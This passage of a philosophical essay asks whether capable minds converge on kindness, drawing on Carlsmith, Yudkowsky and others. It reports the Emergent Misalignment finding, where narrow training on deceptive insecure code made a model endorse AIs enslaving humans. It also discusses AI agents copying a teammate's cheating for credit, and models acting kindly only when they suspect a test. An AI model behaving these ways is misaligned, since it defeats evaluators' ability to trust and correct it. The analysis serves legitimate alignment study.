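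This resembles what the convergence argument predicts, because minds that could talk about anything became loving and, in their own words, blissful. But both were copies of one model trained to be warm and agreeable, so they had even more in common than human twins. Each also responded to the other's tone. If every reply is 10 per cent warmer than the last, the conversation is about 17 times as warm after 30 replies. Slight sarcasm could grow in the same way.

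The copies also didn't have to give anything up to be kind to each other, and there was no third party whose interests they could ignore. Writing about bliss doesn't show that the writer feels any, since the human books a model is trained on contain many descriptions of mystical joy.

Other training can take a model in the opposite direction. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

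In another version, the users in the examples asked for insecure code to teach a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but training on it didn't make the model hostile. So the hostile model seems to have learned something from the deception and applied it far beyond programming.

If unkind traits come as a package, kind ones may too, and a mind that acquired a little honesty or concern might acquire more. This would help the convergence argument, because more starting points would lead to kindness. But more would also lead to hostility, and Betley and colleagues needed only a narrow set of training examples to push a friendly model towards it. For this model, at least, kindness was not permanent. However, the researchers chose the training, and a mind that controlled its own training might have refused it.

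Models could also become alike by copying one another. Suppose one agent in a team of AI agents gets credit for a task by cheating. If its teammates see that the cheating worked, they may start to cheat too, and other agents may then copy them.

Such agents would have converged on bad behaviour because of the agents around them, not because of anything they had worked out about what is worth wanting. An agent that cheats because its neighbours do may not value cheating for its own sake. It may have inferred that cheating is acceptable there, as a new employee might after seeing everyone pad their expenses. Still, anyone who expects a society of AIs to make its members kinder has to explain why kindness would spread more easily than cheating.

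### Does learning itself favour moral minds?

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that the way minds learn links their intelligence to their goals. Suppose engineers want a program to win the video game Minecraft. If they reward it only for winning, it will almost never receive a reward and will learn very little. If they instead reward it for exploring and collecting materials, it will learn much more and win more often. Evolution may have done something similar by giving us a love of children and friends rather than a wish to spread our genes.

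On this view, some values make a learner more successful, and some of these may be moral values. Loyalty, for example, may be one of the shortcuts that Millidge described for minds that can't calculate everything. Morality in a trained AI would then be evidence that capable minds tend to develop morals, at least when they learn the way brains and neural networks do.

The argument is a good reason to doubt that every goal is equally *likely* in a capable mind, though it doesn't show that any goal is impossible. But the values that helped in Minecraft were exploring and gathering resources, which a conqueror also values. To conclude that capable minds would tend to value kindness, we need to know that a mind learns better when it cares about others, including those who can do nothing for it.

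A related argument is that any mind with a goal must judge some actions better than others, and so has the beginnings of a morality. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would consider it a mistake to melt down a box of paperclips, and it might have to weigh a safe plan against a risky one. But these judgements are all about what leads to more paperclips. Such judgements need not be moral, since a burglar also distinguishes good plans from bad ones.

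The moral behaviour of present language models is weak evidence for either argument, because their training is a more obvious explanation. They learned from a vast amount of human writing in which people praise kindness, and developers then rewarded them for being considerate. Similar behaviour would be much more surprising in a system trained only on physics and chess.

### When a model suspects a test

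Another weakness of all the evidence about AI is that a model may behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Evaluators have found that some recent models remark during a test that they may be in one.

An unkind model might behave kindly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects 90 tests out of 100, it will behave kindly in those 90. A kind model that sometimes misunderstands what people need might get the same score. The two would act very differently once they were sure nobody was checking, but we couldn't tell them apart by their scores.

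A model's kindness may be sincere even if the model suspects it is being tested. A good nurse, for example, is gentle with patients whether or not an inspector is present. Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes a scene is staged may take less care because no real person would be hurt, just as a peaceful person may shoot dozens of people in a video game.

People present a similar problem. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, 66 per cent of ethicists said they had given at least 3 per cent of their income to charity, compared with 42 per cent of other philosophers. The researchers had promised half the professors that they would donate $10 to charity if the professor returned the survey. The promise made no difference to the ethicists, 59 per cent of whom replied with or without it, but it raised the response rate from 59 to 67 per cent among the other philosophers,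 who had reported giving less.

Researchers can check what professors say against voting records, library shelves and replies to emails from fictitious students. These checks work because the professors don't realise anyone is studying them. The same checks are harder to run on a model that has read about such experiments and treats an unexpected email as a possible test.

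## If minds did converge on kindness and enjoyment, would the result be good by our lights?

A mind could be sincerely kind in every test and still go on to do things that most people would hate, because "kindness" covers different values. A kind mind may want to help existing beings get what they want, only to avoid harming them, or to maximize total welfare, regardless of who has it.

Suppose an old man lives alone in a draughty farmhouse. He would be happier in a care home, but he wants to stay. A mind that helps people get what they want mends his roof. A mind that only avoids harming him leaves him and his roof alone. A mind that maximises welfare moves him to the care home and gives the house to a family of six. Yet all of these minds would stop a burglar from beating him up, so we can learn little from everyday behaviour about which kind of kindness a mind has.

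"Enjoyment" is just as vague. A mind might value its own enjoyment, the enjoyment of beings it knows, or the total amount in the universe. A mind that values the total could endanger humans, even if it is neither selfish nor cruel.

### One life or a thousand

The energy and materials that keep one woman alive might instead run a thousand designed minds on a computer, each enjoying itself as much as she does. A mind that cares only about total enjoyment would replace her, because the thousand would together enjoy a thousand times as much. A mind that helps existing beings get what they want would keep her, because she wants to live and the thousand don't exist yet. A mind that avoids harm would also keep her, though it may build the thousand somewhere else.

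A maximising mind that dislikes killing may still kill her. If it counts a killing as equal to the loss of 500 lives' enjoyment, replacing her is still worth 1,000 − 500 = 500 lives' enjoyment, compared with 1 for keeping her alive. The penalty would have to be more than 999 to protect her, and even that would be too small once better computers could run a million minds on the same resources. A rule against killing would apply however many minds the computers could run.

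In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith points out that utilitarianism, like the paperclip maximiser of the title, is "omnicidal", at least in theory and with enough power. Human bodies use atoms very inefficiently compared with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He adds that choosing a richer ideal than pleasure makes no difference, since existing people are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce that either.

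Sparing everyone might take only a tiny share of such a mind's resources, but a strict maximiser would want even that share. The trace kindness that Christiano described could be enough for the mind to spare everyone, provided that kindness was directed at beings who already exist. If it was directed at welfare in general, the mind would give the resources to the thousand.

A mind that started out caring about existing beings might also stop favouring them if it found no good reason why those who happen to be alive this century should matter more than all those it could create. Many people no longer try to please the gods their ancestors worshipped, and they don't feel any less caring for it. A mind might likewise give up its special concern for living humans without feeling any less caring.

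One reply is that a mind that cares about people now can foresee where this reasoning leads, and so has a reason not to follow it. A mind can also be kind without maximising kindness, just as a neighbour can be kind without searching for the kindest possible use of her afternoon. I think this is a good reply, but it assumes the mind notices the danger before its values have shifted.

### Beings above us

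A mind could also turn against us by extending a ranking that most people accept. We usually think humans matter more than mice, partly because humans understand more and have richer lives. A mind that learned from human writing might accept this reasoning and conclude that possible beings who surpass us as much as we surpass mice would matter more than we do. It would still save a child before a dog and might give sensible advice about hospital budgets, so we would discover the disagreement only when it met such beings or became able to build them.

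A mind that valued kindness and enjoyment could still end up killing us without hating us or even meaning to. People who plan a reservoir seldom consider the squirrels in the valley. If the mind thought that superior beings could make much better use of the Earth, it might see every year spent looking after us as a terrible waste.

Someone could try to end the ranking at our level by counting all beings above a certain threshold equally. That would protect us from better beings but not from more numerous ones, because the mind could fill the universe with as many minds as possible just above the threshold. The mind would also have to decide how to count minds that can merge and later split.

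We could instead build minds committed to humanity in particular, as a government is to its own citizens. This would be safer for us, but it would give up some of the impartiality that made universal kindness attractive. A mind that always put humans first might treat conscious machines or aliens as we treat the squirrels.

The argument doesn't show that a mind would probably extend the ranking in this way. Most people who rank humans above mice don't think geniuses may kill everyone else to make room for more geniuses, and a mind that learned from human writing would come across their view too. But we couldn't find out whether the mind shared it by testing only ordinary cases.

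### The Superhappies

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* partly to illustrate his views about the nature of morality. In it, a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters think it is right to eat their own children, who are conscious and take days to die. The Superhappies are affectionate, honest and far more advanced than humans. Their first message includes the words "we love you and we want you to be super happy".

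In the fifth part, *Three Worlds Decide* (2009), the Superhappies propose that all three species change. Humans and Babyeaters would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Superhappies would learn to make art that humans like, acquire a sense of humour and seek more complex pleasures, as long as their total pleasure didn't fall much. The Babyeaters would eat their children only before the children became conscious. To compensate them, humans and Superhappies would have extra infants and eat most of them at that stage too.

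This offer is remarkably fair, because the Superhappies would give something in return for every change they demand, which the humans hadn't thought of doing for the Babyeaters. It seems to Akon, the human commander, that the Superhappies would have proposed the same thing if they had been weaker. But they don't seem to allow anyone to refuse. They expect to change the Babyeaters by force, and they destroy a Babyeater ship as soon as the humans say they aren't allied with it. Akon believes the changes would make humans "something less than human", though not much less, because they would still have stories and love.

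The Superhappies have the values that the convergence argument predicts, including concern for outsiders and the weak. They value enjoyment, care about beings very unlike themselves, and will give up some of what they want for others. But they are unwilling to let people keep their troubles, even when those people want to.

Readers disagreed about how bad this was. In one ending, humans kill 15 billion of their own people to prevent the change, and some readers thought that far worse than a life without pain. One commenter proposed switching pain off by default and letting anyone who wanted it turn it on. This would answer the most reasonable part of the Superhappies' complaint, that human children suffer without having agreed to it.

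Another reader asked what would happen to the Superhappies if they kept meeting new species and compromising with each. If every meeting moved them halfway towards the other side, less than a thousandth of their original outlook would remain after ten meetings. Even if each bargain were fair, together they could remove nearly everything the Superhappies originally cared about.

According to a forum summary of Yudkowsky's essay *Serious Stories*, he suspects that pleasure would still mean something without pain to contrast it with. He would nevertheless prefer a world with more pleasure and no pointless, grinding pain to one with no pain at all, though he doesn't know whether the world he prefers could last. Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering, would presumably find the Superhappies' offer much more attractive. So even humans who have thought hard about the question may disagree about whether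 a kind and joyful mind would improve or damage us.

### Small differences taken to the limit

Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks how far such disagreements between humans could go. Several of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with futures that Yudkowsky considers almost worthless, such as one perfect experience repeated forever. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be something like paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

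Two sets of values can agree about nearly all ordinary choices but conflict when someone pursues them to the limit. Carlsmith quotes Alexander's examples. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but at the extreme, utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while believers might have everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, are often similar people who think in similar ways, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it.

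For example, Ben might care only about pleasure, while Alice wants both pleasure and novelty. They have 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure (*p*) and novelty (*n*). Ben scores the result as *p*, and Alice scores it as √(*pn*). They would both welcome a change from 10 units of each to 20 of each. But if Ben controls everything, he puts all 100 units into pleasure, and Alice's score is zero. Alice would prefer to split the units evenly, which gives each of them a score of 50.

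Now suppose Ben gives up a tenth of the resources for Alice's sake. His score falls from 100 to 90, while hers rises from 0 to √(90 × 10) = 30, which is 60 per cent of her highest possible score. The difference in their values is disastrous for Alice only if Ben has complete control and gives no weight to what she wants.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that humans should see one another as paperclip maximisers. Anyone who took the argument that far would have to distrust everybody else, and even the person they would become after reading a moving book. He thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining a single agent that controls everything and pursues its values as far as possible. Humans have always had different values, and we get along partly because none of us has that much control. But dividing power isn't enough, because a world shared by staple maximisers and thumb-tack maximisers might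 have nothing good in it.

Small differences may do less damage than this argument suggests. Katja Grace, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, says human faces could be called fragile because a face without a nose hardly looks human. Yet programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A mind that learned human values imperfectly might likewise make many small errors without losing anything essential. A commenter on the essay added that if new beings with different values always made the world worse for you, ordinary population growth would too. Few people think they would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion.

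### What a kind mind would leave alone

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes niceness as giving other agents' wishes some intrinsic weight. If aliens don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them, whatever they do with their time. He doesn't think we should give equal weight to every possible agent's wishes, since some possible agents are sadists.

He imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They are honest, helpful and law-abiding, and they keep boxes of paperclips in their garages the way other people collect stamps. Most of us would think this was their own business. He then supposes that they work so hard and cooperate so well that they come to own most of the universe, without cheating or threatening anybody. Everyone else keeps plenty of space and lives as they like, but nearly all the distant galaxies become paperclips.

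Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but a very different disaster from one in which the paperclip lovers killed everybody. People who talk about a mind having the "wrong values" often fail to distinguish the two. A mind that respects everyone alive might still do nothing worthwhile with the stars, and one that kills us all might go on to fill them with joy.

Respect of this kind depends on boundaries, which mark out what each person controls, such as their body and their home. Boundaries don't protect everything done within them, since you may not torture a child in your own living room. They help distinguish the Superhappies' two plans. Changing the Babyeaters would stop them from hurting their children, while removing embarrassment from human adults would mostly interfere with how those adults live their own lives. Carlsmith notices that when Yudkowsky wants intervention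 to seem justified, he imagines aliens that cause suffering, not ones that merely waste their time.

Respecting boundaries also leaves many questions open, such as whether wild animals have a right to their territory, or whether a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor staple lovers. And Carlsmith explicitly doesn't claim that this ethic is natural enough for many kinds of agent to converge on it. So minds might all come to care about welfare without coming to respect people's boundaries.

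### Would strange successors be worth having?

Someone can object to a mind that replaces us and still think that future minds needn't resemble us to be valuable. Yudkowsky describes a good future as one in which conscious beings care about each other and have fun, without mentioning humans or any human pleasure. Beings that shared memories instead of talking, and whose greatest joy had no name in any human language, could fit this description.

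The forum post *Morally valuable post-human futures?* gives a more sceptical answer. It describes an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain". Nobody thinks that moving the switch to "pleasure" makes the world better, so a system can reach its goal without anything good happening. The author therefore values experiences to the extent that they resemble human ones. The author reluctantly accepts that, on this view, people whose minds differ more from the author's, such as people from distant cultures, would count as slightly less conscious.

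A commenter replied that a species without love or humour would be wrong to see no value in ours. The author answered that such a species would disagree with us, but that nobody could show it was objectively wrong. The commenter then imagined aliens who hate being stabbed but have never felt anything like being burned. If they valued only experiences similar to their own, they would see no reason to save humans from burning to death.

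Even if nobody could prove these aliens wrong, we can still decide what is good by our own lights. Most of us would want the aliens to care about a pain they had never felt, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss their joys because we have never felt them. The switch is a good reason to require that somebody is really enjoying something, but not that the enjoyment is familiar. But it may be very hard to tell whether a strange mind enjoys anything, and a mistake could fill the universe with the equivalent of switches.

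The commenter suggested dividing resources between humans as they are and the minds that seem best from an impartial point of view. If we were unsure which strange minds were conscious, we could also support several kinds. Like Ben's concession to Alice, this gives up some of what would be ideal on each view to avoid a result that would be worthless on one of them.

Successors look especially valuable if the alternative is a small human population that never leaves the Earth. A population of half a billion that lasted a million years would live 5 × 10^14 years of life in total. Bostrom's low estimate is that the reachable universe could support 10^34 years of human life. If successors lived that many years, and each year was worth only 1 per cent as much as a human one, their future would be worth 2 × 10^17 times as much as that of the humans on Earth.

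This is a strong argument for welcoming successors who don't harm us, but a much weaker one for letting them kill us, because it relies on the same kind of addition that favored replacing one woman with a thousand designed minds. A commenter on *An even deeper atheism* pointed out that the Neanderthals are gone and the world doesn't seem much less valuable for it. That is a fair point about the world that followed, but it would have been little comfort to a Neanderthal whose children were starving.

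### Which kindness would each route lead to?

If Pearce is right that feeling everyone's joy and pain makes a mind kind, such a mind would probably maximise welfare. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce calls for an impartial "God's-eye-view" in ethics. From that viewpoint, the woman's pain matters as much as anyone's, but the fact that she is already alive might count for little if she could be replaced painlessly. Such a mind would value enjoyment wherever it occurred and might well make the Superhappies' offer.

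Arguments from reason lead to different kinds of kindness. If every rational mind accepted Parfit's claim that agony is bad whoever feels it, they would all have a reason to prevent agony, but that claim alone wouldn't give them a reason to let people refuse their help. Korsgaard's argument would lead them to respect other beings that act for reasons, perhaps including the old man's decision to stay in his farmhouse. Petersen's machine would look for a goal that fits the goals of all creatures, so it would tend to help them get what they want. Smith's ideal agents would want others to be able to satisfy their desires, and also want not to interfere with them. None of the last three arguments gives enjoyment any special importance.

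The practical need to explore could at most produce minds that enjoy their own lives. Living among other minds would mainly teach them not to harm those who could retaliate, and perhaps to respect boundaries more generally, which they could do without helping anybody or enjoying anything. If minds pick up a little kindness because they are messy, as Christiano suggested, they might use a small part of their resources to help existing creatures and the rest for something else. A mind that became kind by learning from humans could have any mixture of these values, since humans have them all and seldom have to choose between them.

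The routes that would do most to make minds care about the weak therefore don't always protect the weak from unwanted help. A mind with perfect empathy might rebuild us for our own good, while one that had learned restraint by dealing with rivals would have little reason to show us any. Smith's argument comes closest to offering both care and restraint, but it gives no reason to expect either from a tyrant too powerful to need anyone's goodwill.
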